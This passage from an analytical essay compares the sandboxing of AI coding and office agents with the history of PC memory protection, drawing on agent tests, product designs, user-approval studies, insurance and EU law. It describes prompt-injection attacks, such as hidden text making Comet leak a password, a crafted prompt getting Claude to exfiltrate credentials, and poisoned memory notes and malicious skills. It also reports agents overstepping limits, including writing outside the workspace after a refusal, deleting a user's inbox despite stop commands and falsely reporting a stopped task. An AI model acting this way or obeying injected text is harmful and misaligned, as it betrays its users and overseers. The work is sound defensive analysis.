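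The two studies seem to disagree about process isolation because they count different things as memory. Pirch and colleagues, who found process isolation in none of their four agents, mean the model's context, which nothing divides. Li and colleagues mean the computer's memory, which page tables protect. They treat the context as part of the processor and leave it out of their count.

*Ring-0 by Default* compares the inside of an agent to ring 0, the processor's most privileged level. Text from a web page can lead to actions with the same authority as the user's own request. The agent's commands still run in ring 3, like those of other programs, and can't overwrite the kernel.

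Li and colleagues also checked common defenses against the three requirements for a reference monitor. Rules written into the model's instructions met none, because the model might not follow the rules, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify how the model will respond. A sandbox enforced by the host computer met all three.

The count of 65 missing mechanisms is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested only 25 of the 116 mechanisms. They relied on earlier evidence for 7 more and on their own analysis for the other 84. Testing changed 2 of the 25 verdicts (8%), both from missing to degraded. If 8% of the 84 verdicts based on analysis were wrong in the same way, about 7 fewer mechanisms would be missing, leaving 58, or half of the total. But the error rate for missing mechanisms could be higher than 8%, because Li and colleagues chose which mechanisms to test and had not initially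 rated all 25 as missing.

The count also gives a debugger as much weight as a privilege boundary. It is good evidence that agents gained the functions of an operating system without most of the protections, but it does not measure how dangerous the agents are.

### Tests of three coding agents

Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run started in a new container with no route to the internet. All three agents used the same OpenAI model, so the differences between them probably came from the software around it. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the runtime would block no matter what a model did. In others, which they repeated five times, the model chose its own actions.

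By default, Claude Code asked for approval before writing outside its workspace, the folder it was working in, while Codex CLI relied on a sandbox enforced by the kernel. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all have a mode that turns such checks off so that the agent can work without interruption. In this mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the workspace, but the check applied only to that tool, not to the whole process. When the model was in control, it wrote a file outside the workspace in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused.

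| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model reached an internal network address | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs in which the model printed another process's secret when asked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stopping a background task | Reported success, but the process kept running | Worked | Had no tool for it |

The two zeros reflect the model's behavior, since neither runtime would have prevented the action. With Claude Code, the model never tried to reach the address, and with Gemini CLI, it masked the secret before printing it. Memory protection did not keep the secret safe because the operating system lets a user's processes read one another's settings, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

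Agents can also start sub-agents to work on parts of a task. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can have a second model review actions before they happen. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the reviewing model, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both agents blocked the action every time, as intended. They did not test whether an attacker could get the reviewing model to approve something harmful.

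With only five runs, even a result of 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Some of the failures occurred only with the checks turned off, a setting users choose when they accept more risk. Codex CLI's default sandbox is a better design than a check in a single tool, because the kernel can apply the same limits to every command the agent starts.

### Four kinds of boundary

Companies have mostly tried to confine the whole agent, or at least the commands it runs, without adding protections inside it. The table compares four products, using Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* and Microsoft's documentation.

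| Product | Boundary | On by default | Intended users | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox | Apparently not | Developers | Reading files, and the process that decides which commands to confine |
| Claude Cowork, first version | Virtual machine | Yes | People doing general office work | Services the user connects |
| Windows agent workspace | Separate account and session | No, as of December 2025 | Windows testers | Programs and folders open to every user of the computer |
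| Microsoft Execution Containers | Confined process or separate session | No, developers or administrators must set them up | Developers and companies | Agents that do not use them, and any part the developer leaves out |

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve every write, command and network connection. Within weeks people were paying less attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to the workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's default mode still relied on prompts, which suggests that users have to turn the sandbox on.

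Fewer permission prompts make the agent more convenient to use, but the protection comes mainly from limits on writing files and using the network. If an injected instruction tells the agent to send a letter to a stranger, a command in the sandbox can read the letter but can't send it. But a process outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

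Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, including three that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed those three. In February 2026, during a security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. In 25 trials, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address 24 times. Because the prompt came from the user, the model's own defenses had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

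### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command was safe, so the first version ran entirely in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings, so injected instructions could not reach files elsewhere on the computer. The user's credentials also stayed outside the virtual machine. Unlike in Claude Code, no outside process could make an exception to these limits.

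Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It considered the loss of security minimal, since the code the agent runs is still confined. It also moved out the local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software on the computer, partly because some of them have to work with databases or other processes outside the virtual machine. These servers now run like any other program the user installs.

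Even the virtual machine did not keep all data in. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the chosen folder could lead Claude to send other files from that folder to a stranger, over a connection that Cowork needed. Anthropic has since closed this route. The virtual machine had worked as designed, but a network filter that Anthropic had written was the weak point. The isolation also meant that companies' security software could no longer monitor activity inside the machine.

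### Separate accounts and containers on Windows

The agent workspace gives each agent its own Windows account and a session with its own desktop, much as Android gives each program its own user ID. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature was in preview in December 2025. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so turned it on for every user on the computer.

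By default, Windows asks the user for permission before an agent's account can open files in the Documents folder. But a single choice covers six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Most people keep nearly all their personal files in these folders, so one approval removes much of the protection.

Microsoft Execution Containers let developers put boundaries of this kind around their own agents. The developer lists the files and network addresses a task needs, and the container enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which announced an early preview in June, describes two versions. The lighter one, which Microsoft calls process isolation, keeps a process in the user's own session but restricts its access to files and the network. The other runs the agent in a separate session with its own account. Microsoft also plans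 to offer small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, which Brink copied to a Windows forum, describes the containers as "now generally available." CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) dates the release to October 7, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) also reports it. In the announcement's example, a coding agent updating a website may change the site's files but only read the server's configuration. If the agent tries to change the configuration because that would be quicker, the container blocks it.

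The general release alone does not confine any agent. In an example from Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code "can run inside containers." If a developer confines only the code, the runtime keeps the user's authority. Companies will eventually be able to manage the containers centrally, but Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the policies for this were coming "soon."

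By June, GitHub's Copilot CLI was already using the containers to confine the code it generates, and OpenClaw could use them to run its main components on Windows. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw on Linux, so their results may not apply to this Windows setup. According to Microsoft's project page, the June preview could not yet filter network traffic by destination on Windows, but the October announcement lists network destinations among the things a developer can restrict.

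### Macs and phones

On the Mac, Apple supplies the mechanisms behind both of Anthropic's boundaries: Seatbelt for Claude Code and a virtualization framework for Cowork. As on Windows, the agent's developer decides whether to use them. Google similarly supplies gVisor, a sandbox for containers, which Anthropic uses on its own servers to run code for its chat service, claude.ai. That code cannot access the files on a user's computer.

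On an iPhone or Android phone, a third-party agent installed as an ordinary app runs in the same kind of sandbox as other apps, so it can't open their private files. But if the user connects the agent to a mail account, the sandbox doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent misuse the mail.

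## The case that AI agents will repeat the delay

People want an agent because it can open their files, read their mail and use their accounts without help. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that this puts agents in their "Windows 95 era." Developers had written inventive software that depended on Windows 95's open access, and Microsoft could not remove that access without breaking thousands of programs. A company that gives its agent broad access now and restricts it later will likewise break whatever its customers have built on that access.

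One of the essay's examples is Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. Researchers posted a Reddit comment containing instructions in white text on a white background. When they asked Comet to summarize the page, it followed the instructions, generated a temporary password for the test victim's Perplexity account and gave it to the attacker. The attack used only abilities that people want in such a browser. Companies respond by adding a filter against each trick as they learn of it, much as antivirus firms did for Windows 95.

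The comparison between PCs and AI agents is about authority, meaning what software is allowed to do, so access to the user's own files is a closer precedent than memory protection. Home users waited sixteen years for memory protection, until Windows XP. But 45 years after the first IBM PC, an ordinary Windows program can still read the user's files without permission. If agents follow that precedent, the delay could be longer than sixteen years.

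### Treating the model as cooperative

Li and colleagues attribute the missing protections to agent developers' assumption that the model is a cooperative component. Operating system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile, and they built each protection against a particular threat, such as interference between processes or tampered software. Between 2022 and 2026, agent developers gave the model a loop in which to act, a standard way to call tools, notes that outlast a session, and skills that anyone can publish. Each arrived as a separate product feature, and almost none came with the protection that an operating system would attach to it. Developers later added partial protections, mostly as advice that the model might not follow.

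Suppose a web page tricks an agent into adding a line to its notes that tells it to send a copy of every new letter to a stranger's address. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all load their notes into the model's input at the next session. Deleting the notes file does not fully remove the line, because a copy remains in the record of the earlier session. This design is sensible if an agent writes only what its user would want, but it becomes dangerous when a stranger can influence the notes.

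Li and colleagues contrast agents with operating systems in general, but their explanation also fits home computers. Apple relied on Macintosh programs to handle movable memory correctly, and Microsoft relied on Windows 95 programs not to damage the system's shared data. Time-sharing systems had to deal with strangers' programs from the start, but a home computer began with one owner and a few programs from a shop. Strangers reached it later, through e-mail and the Internet, when its software already depended on programs behaving well. An agent also starts with one user, and strangers reach it through web pages, messages and skills.

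Training can make a model harder to trick. Pirch and colleagues think such defenses are worthwhile but advise against relying on them alone, because the user's data is so sensitive.

### Skills and connectors that expect full access

Home computers took so long to adopt isolation mainly because of old programs, and agents are quickly acquiring an equivalent in the skills shared on public marketplaces. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 110,046 of these skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. It confirmed that 6,590 of those, or about 10%, did something the user's request had not authorized or the task did not need.

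One of these skills, "deep-work," records the hours its user spends in concentrated work. If the user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill needs only to read that record and draw the chart. But it also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect and send out the computer's network settings and command history.

The 10% figure does not measure how many skills a sandbox would break. Some of the excess actions are malicious, and no user would miss them. But a skill that does only what its user asked may still need the network or a large folder. SkillScope also rewrote skills so that excess actions ran only when a task called for them. Excess actions fell by 89%, and every legitimate task in the test still worked. This result is closer to Apple's experience with Carbon than to Microsoft's with DOS programs, and it suggests that compatibility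 is a smaller obstacle for skills than it was for Windows 95.

The number of agent skills that would need converting may not stay small. Commodore's Amiga launched with no old software to support and had a serious compatibility problem four years later. Skills did not exist three years ago, and marketplaces already hold tens of thousands. According to Li and colleagues, agents install them without signatures or a list of the permissions they need, so a runtime has little information for deciding what to allow. Symbian required developers to supply such a list before they could get a program signed. Until a similar rule applies to skills, new ones will keep adding to the number that somebody will have to convert.

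Connectors, the tool servers that link an agent to other software, can have more rights than their tasks require. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use a common standard for connectors, describes tools for summarizing e-mail that can also delete or send it. When a user loads several connectors, an attacker who tricks the agent gains the combined rights of all of them. Developers request more access when they add features, and they don't give up the old rights when they retire a feature. The catalogue gives examples of this pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

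Confining connectors can also stop them from working. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork's local connectors inside its virtual machine, then moved them out, partly because updates to the virtual machine caused problems with other software the connectors depended on.

### The cost of setting up a sandbox

In 1993, isolation was expensive because it required more memory. For agents, the bigger obstacle is the time it takes the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability has to be configured, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Turning off all permission prompts requires no maintenance but leaves the user unprotected.

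Suppose the user who wanted a weather forecast in a spreadsheet runs the agent in a sandbox with no network access. The first request fails until the user allows the weather site. The next week the agent needs a ferry timetable from another site, and the week after that, a folder of photographs outside the workspace. Each change takes a few minutes and some understanding of what is safe to allow, while a single setting would remove all the restrictions. A user who has never lost anything because of an agent has little reason to keep making these changes.

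Falling memory prices made Windows NT affordable on consumer computers without a redesign. Sandboxing an AI agent takes people's time, which will not get cheaper the way memory did. Companies can reduce the time a sandbox takes, but only if they configure it themselves.

### The race to ship

Anderson expected vendors to leave out security while they competed for a market. Second Thoughts describes the same rush among agent companies, which had released browser and coding agents by 2025 even though malicious instructions could subvert all of them.

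In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argued that companies now lose so much by not deploying agents that the decision heavily favors adoption, provided they can make the products safe. Even a company that takes that condition seriously may be under pressure to interpret it loosely, because customers immediately notice when an agent can't do something but may never notice that it had too much access.

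Phones are some evidence against this prediction, because Apple and Google sandboxed apps even though they were also competing for developers. But phones were new devices, so users had no existing files or habits on them for sandboxing to disrupt. Many agents run on existing desktops that hold decades of personal documents, and a competitor can always offer an agent with fewer restrictions.

### Losses that fall on users

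Much of the harm from an agent's mistakes falls on the person using it. *Second Thoughts* quotes a 2025 notice from Anthropic recommending that users of an experimental feature monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) begins with a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Users can also lose money, because model companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. Li and colleagues found no limit on the number of tokens an agent could use.

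Many of these losses are accidents that affect one person or company at a time. Anthropic's incident log records that one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and that another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. Like the crashes on Windows 95, these scattered losses put little pressure on a company to change.

Attacks may also take time to become common. Second Thoughts reported no known cases of prompt injection harming people outside researchers' tests, apart from a few clumsy attempts to influence reviews of scientific papers. It noted that viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after the first personal computers went on sale, but predicted that agents would have less time. Researchers have since found hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. But if companies wait for an obvious disaster before restricting agents'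 access, people will have years to build things that depend on unrestricted access.

### How people answer agents' prompts

Permission prompts let a company offer both broad access and some protection, which is why Windows Vista and Claude Code relied on them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts turned off. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

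People seem to use approval prompts less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic found that experienced users did this about twice as often, though they also interrupted the agent more.

As on Vista, a high approval rate may mean only that most requests are harmless. To find out how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which part of their behavior was under study, and approving the command did nothing. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5%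 refused after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because they had no code of their own at risk, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if people at work refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

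Fathi reported that home administrators on Vista approved 89 to 91% of prompts. Both companies counted approvals as a share of all prompts, without separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and neither count can include people who had turned the prompts off. Vista's prompts were typically about a program or setting that the user had just opened, and many sessions had none. In Claude Code, the prompts are about commands that the agent chose, and Anthropic says they can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Because of these differences, the higher approval rate does not show that today's users are less careful than Vista's. Fathi also did not report how often people refused harmful requests, so there is no Vista figure to compare with the 13.6%.

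People can still be careful when they think a decision matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

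In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey can't establish why, and heavy users may both review less closely and hear about more incidents. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that news of other people's losses will make users careful.

Companies should not take users' repeated approval of an agent's actions as consent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were wary of actions that were destructive, involved sensitive data or went beyond the task, and how closely they checked depended partly on time pressure. Salerno and colleagues concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat it as a lasting preference.

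In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions.

### Developers and ordinary users

Most of this evidence comes from people who write software. They run unfamiliar commands every day and may be more impatient with interruptions than typical consumers. Yan's study, by contrast, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Its 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it.

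The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But Yan's test was easier. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for improper actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many harmless ones. Yan's result shows that people without technical training can supervise an agent for a few minutes when they understand the prompts, but not how they would respond to the fiftieth prompt.

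Another group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table shows how often each group approved the improper actions when asked about them.

| Action outside the task | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people who had written rules |
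|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but made the protection worse. This group blocked only about 40% of the improper actions, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They felt no less in control than the others did. The groups were small and no real money or messages were at stake, but the result suggests that ordinary users will not set firm limits even when a company makes it easy. Households similarly left Windows XP's standard accounts unused.

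The objection also includes evidence against a long delay. Anthropic relied on prompts in Claude Code partly because developers could judge a command, but it gave the office workers who use Cowork a stricter boundary. According to Anthropic's support pages, new Cowork sessions now run on the company's servers by default, each in a sandbox that lasts only for that session. Anthropic thus gave the stronger default to its less technical customers, whereas Windows computers in offices isolated programs years before those in homes did.

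## The case that AI agents will be isolated sooner

A home buyer who wanted Windows NT's protection in 1993 had to spend several hundred dollars on memory, whereas a sandbox for an AI agent runs on the computer its user already has. Page tables, separate accounts and virtual machines all existed before AI agents, so developers only have to choose among them and set them up.

### What a sandbox costs

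The remaining technical drawback is delay, because an agent runs many short commands and each may need its own sandbox. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured this delay for a Linux sandbox they had written, which runs without administrator rights. Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders the command may read. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which Internet address it tries to reach, the kernel pauses the command while a supervisor process decides.

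On a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, 5 milliseconds more than without it. Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. At 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds to each minute of work and Docker nearly 8 seconds. A database ran at practically full speed in Sandlock and at 76% in Docker. Checking a network message added 35 millionths of a second, far less than the tenth of a second to ten seconds that a request to a language model takes.

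These are preliminary results from one machine, and Wang and Zheng were testing their own tool. All ten cases of allowed and forbidden behavior they checked came out as intended, and four common programming tools ran unmodified once they had access to temporary folders. Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the Linux kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines where hostile users share a computer. But even Docker's delay is tolerable for most tasks, so the conclusion that isolation now adds little overhead doesn't depend on Sandlock's exact figures.

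Sandlock can also undo some accidents. If an agent tidying a folder deletes forty letters, Sandlock can record the deletions separately and leave the originals in place until the user accepts the changes. It can't take back an e-mail the agent has already sent.

A developer can also split a task into stages with different rights. One stage reads the user's letters but has no network access, and another uses the network but can't open the letters. This begins to address the lack of protection inside agents, though the developer must divide the task correctly, and an attacker who tricks one stage can still use it to pass misleading text to the next.

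### From OpenClaw to Windows containers

OpenClaw appeared on November 24, 2025, under an earlier name. Microsoft announced the preview of its Execution Containers just over six months later, on June 2, 2026, and made them generally available on October 7, a little more than ten months after OpenClaw appeared.

| Stage | Memory protection on PCs | Containers for agents on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80386 chip, 1985 | OpenClaw, November 2025 |
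| First version | OS/2, 1987 (2 years) | Preview, June 2026 (6 months) |
| Finished product that people had to choose | Windows NT, 1993 (8 years) | General release, October 2026 (10 months) |
| On by default in the system most homes bought | Windows XP, 2001 (16 years) | Not yet |
| On by default for most users | 2003–04 (18 to 19 years) | Not yet |

Comparing ten months with sixteen years would exaggerate the difference, because Windows XP isolated programs for everyone who bought it, whereas the containers protect people only if their agent's developer uses them. Windows NT is a closer match, and by that measure Microsoft moved about nine times as fast with agents as it had with Windows. Counting instead from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, gives nineteen months, or about five times as fast.

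Microsoft moved quickly partly because it could build the containers from controls already in Windows, while NT had required a new operating system. Agent isolation should keep this advantage as long as the existing controls suit agents.

A stricter default can also reach people sooner. Windows XP took about seventeen months to reach a third of computers, partly because many people got it only when they replaced their machines. Agent software commonly updates itself. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox mentions four releases that changed the sandbox's settings or behavior. In August 2026 the company also changed who reviews the agent's actions, and users didn't have to buy anything to get the change. Updates can loosen protection just as quickly, as when Anthropic moved Cowork's main loop out of its virtual machine.

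Nobody has more than about a year of habits and skills built around OpenClaw, either, whereas people had been writing Windows programs that shared memory for nearly ten years when Microsoft released Windows 95. SkillScope succeeded in rewriting skills, which suggests that it is feasible to convert the existing ones while there are still few of them.

### Converting old software with AI

AI might also make older programs easier to convert. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how Claude had ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Every's estimate for converting a single Macintosh program for Rhapsody was a year, and many of Firefox's add-on developers gave up before Mozilla finished its change. If an agent could do most of this work in days,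 fewer companies would probably refuse to do it.

That is an inference, since Bun's port was not an attempt to fit a program into a sandbox. A port has a clear goal, which is to make the new program do what the old one did. Isolation takes abilities away, so somebody has to decide which ones a program needs. If a calendar skill reads the user's whole mailbox, its code may not show whether it has a good reason to.

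An abandoned program may also have nobody willing to supervise the conversion. And the same AI tools let people write new skills that rely on full access, perhaps faster than anyone converts the old ones. Automated conversion probably helps most with large desktop programs that agents have to work with, because most skills are short enough to rewrite by hand.

### Companies that buy agents

Households had little influence over Microsoft in the 1990s. Banks and governments have much more influence over software makers, and some have already objected to unconfined agents. In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted the use of the agent OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* advises running it only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. Sophos sells security products,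 but its advice matches what Pirch and colleagues found when they attacked OpenClaw.

Vendors now offer controls for such customers. A company can require Claude Code's sandbox for all its developers and make the program exit if the sandbox can't start. Microsoft sells a service that finds agents on employees' computers, starting with OpenClaw, and rents out separate cloud PCs for agents to run on. As of October, it had not yet released its planned central controls for the new containers.

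This demand weakens an old obstacle, that few customers would pay for isolation. Windows NT is a precedent, but offices had it for eight years before Windows XP brought its isolation to homes. A similar delay is less likely now because the containers are part of Windows 11, which both offices and homes use. A developer who adds them to satisfy companies has little reason to remove them for everyone else. But the setting that makes the containers compulsory is for IT administrators, whom most households don't have.

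### Defaults set by platform owners

Microsoft can also make the choice for developers. *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* describes a registry of connectors in Windows. By default, each connector in the registry will run in a contained environment with its own identity and a log of its actions. Microsoft planned to offer this first as a preview for developers. It would address a gap in Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, whose local connectors run with the user's full access, but it would not contain connectors that developers distribute outside the registry.

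Microsoft set a precedent with Service Pack 2. It knew that the stricter defaults would break some programs, and it could impose them because developers had nowhere else to go. Agent developers seem to need less pressure. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft about working together, and the two built a Windows app that runs in the containers. Millward reported that by October, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Replit were among the agents that supported the containers. Perplexity, whose Comet browser had leaked a password to an attacker, was among the companies expected to follow.

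Adobe had refused to rewrite its programs for Rhapsody, but Microsoft is asking for much less. A developer can confine only the commands that the model generates and leave the rest of the program alone. The same description of a command's rights works on Windows, macOS and Linux. This removes much of the extra work that once gave developers a reason to resist. But because only the commands need to be confined, a company can truthfully advertise support for the containers while most of its agent runs outside them.

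The containers may also reduce users' work. An agent that can't reach a site with a ferry timetable can explain what is blocking it, choose a permitted alternative or ask for access. Asking is better than failing without explanation, but it brings back permission prompts, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all of those.

### Insurers

Most businesses carry liability insurance, and for a while many policies neither included nor excluded harm done by AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude it. The same month, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in the United States, and no replacement coverage on sale from insurers in the state-regulated market. By November, the exclusions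 were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Other insurers see a market in covering AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) reports additions to cyber policies confirming that those policies cover AI.

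Both approaches could encourage isolation. Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, an average of $10,000 a year, and running it in a container would halve that chance. The container then saves an average of $5,000 a year. If the company's policy covers the loss at a fixed price, the insurer keeps that saving. If the policy excludes AI, the company keeps it. If the insurer gives a discount for containers, the two share it. In the last two cases, the company has a reason to ask for an isolated agent. Few buyers had such a reason when crashes and data loss cost vendors nothing.

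After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to sign in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They could also require sandboxes for AI agents, but they would first need evidence of which sandboxes prevent losses, and agents are too new to have produced many claims.

Broad exclusions may instead lead to arguments over what counts as AI. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker with a commercial interest in wider cover, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons also expects disputes over cover (2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). If companies don't know whether they are insured, they have no clear reason to buy a safer agent. Households feel this pressure even less, because these policies are for businesses.

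### American standards

NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards in February. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so NIST's work is the weakest of the outside pressures for now.

A good standard would help with the market for lemons that Anderson describes, in which buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Buyers learn little from the word "sandbox". Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, whereas Cowork's first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. A standard could require companies to state what the sandbox confines and whether it is on by default.

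The government's C2 rating did something similar for Windows NT. A 1987 federal policy called for protection at that level in many shared government systems by 1992, which gave vendors a reason to seek the rating. But NT's rating applied only to a computer that was not on a network, and it didn't help home users, who kept buying Windows 95. A standard for agents could fail in the same way if companies earn approval for a locked-down setup that few customers use.

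### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law could reach products that people use at home. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and devices that connect to a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027, and manufacturers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

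Those requirements include a secure default configuration and limits on the ways an attacker can reach a product. They are aimed at vendors that ship security features turned off, as Microsoft did with Windows XP's first firewall. Britain set a narrow precedent in April 2024, when it banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer devices.

It is harder to judge whether an agent without a sandbox is secure by default than whether a camera comes with the password "admin," because the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's own assessment of the risks. A company could argue that permission prompts, or a second model that reviews each action, are enough. If regulators reject that argument, isolation by default could reach Europe just over two years after OpenClaw appeared. Vendors would probably find it simpler to sell the same version elsewhere, though they wouldn't have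 to.

The Act doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies as part of a business, and it places lighter duties on nonprofit organizations that support open-source projects. OpenClaw, the agent that failed the most tests, now belongs to a foundation, so it may have the fewest obligations under the Act.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not negligent. Member states have to write it into their own laws, so its effects will begin unevenly.

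Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and erases a family's photographs. A typical software license of the 1990s would have disclaimed responsibility for the loss. Under the directive, the destruction of personal data counts as damage, and the manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. If a defect in the agent contributed to the loss, the manufacturer also can't reduce its liability by blaming the page's author.

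The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. But a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Judd had faced a similar problem of proof with Citibank's cash machines. American banks had good reason to prevent fraud once they had to refund disputed withdrawals.

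No court has yet decided whether the lack of a sandbox is a defect under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover the loss of privacy alone, which is one of the most likely kinds of harm. If the agent sends the family's letters to a stranger instead of erasing the photographs, nothing has been destroyed, and the family might have a claim only under data-protection law. Open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt here too, but a company that sells a product built on it is not.

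So the directive gives vendors a stronger reason to stop agents from deleting files than from leaking them. A sandbox can prevent both, but a vendor worried mainly about this law might settle for automatic backups.

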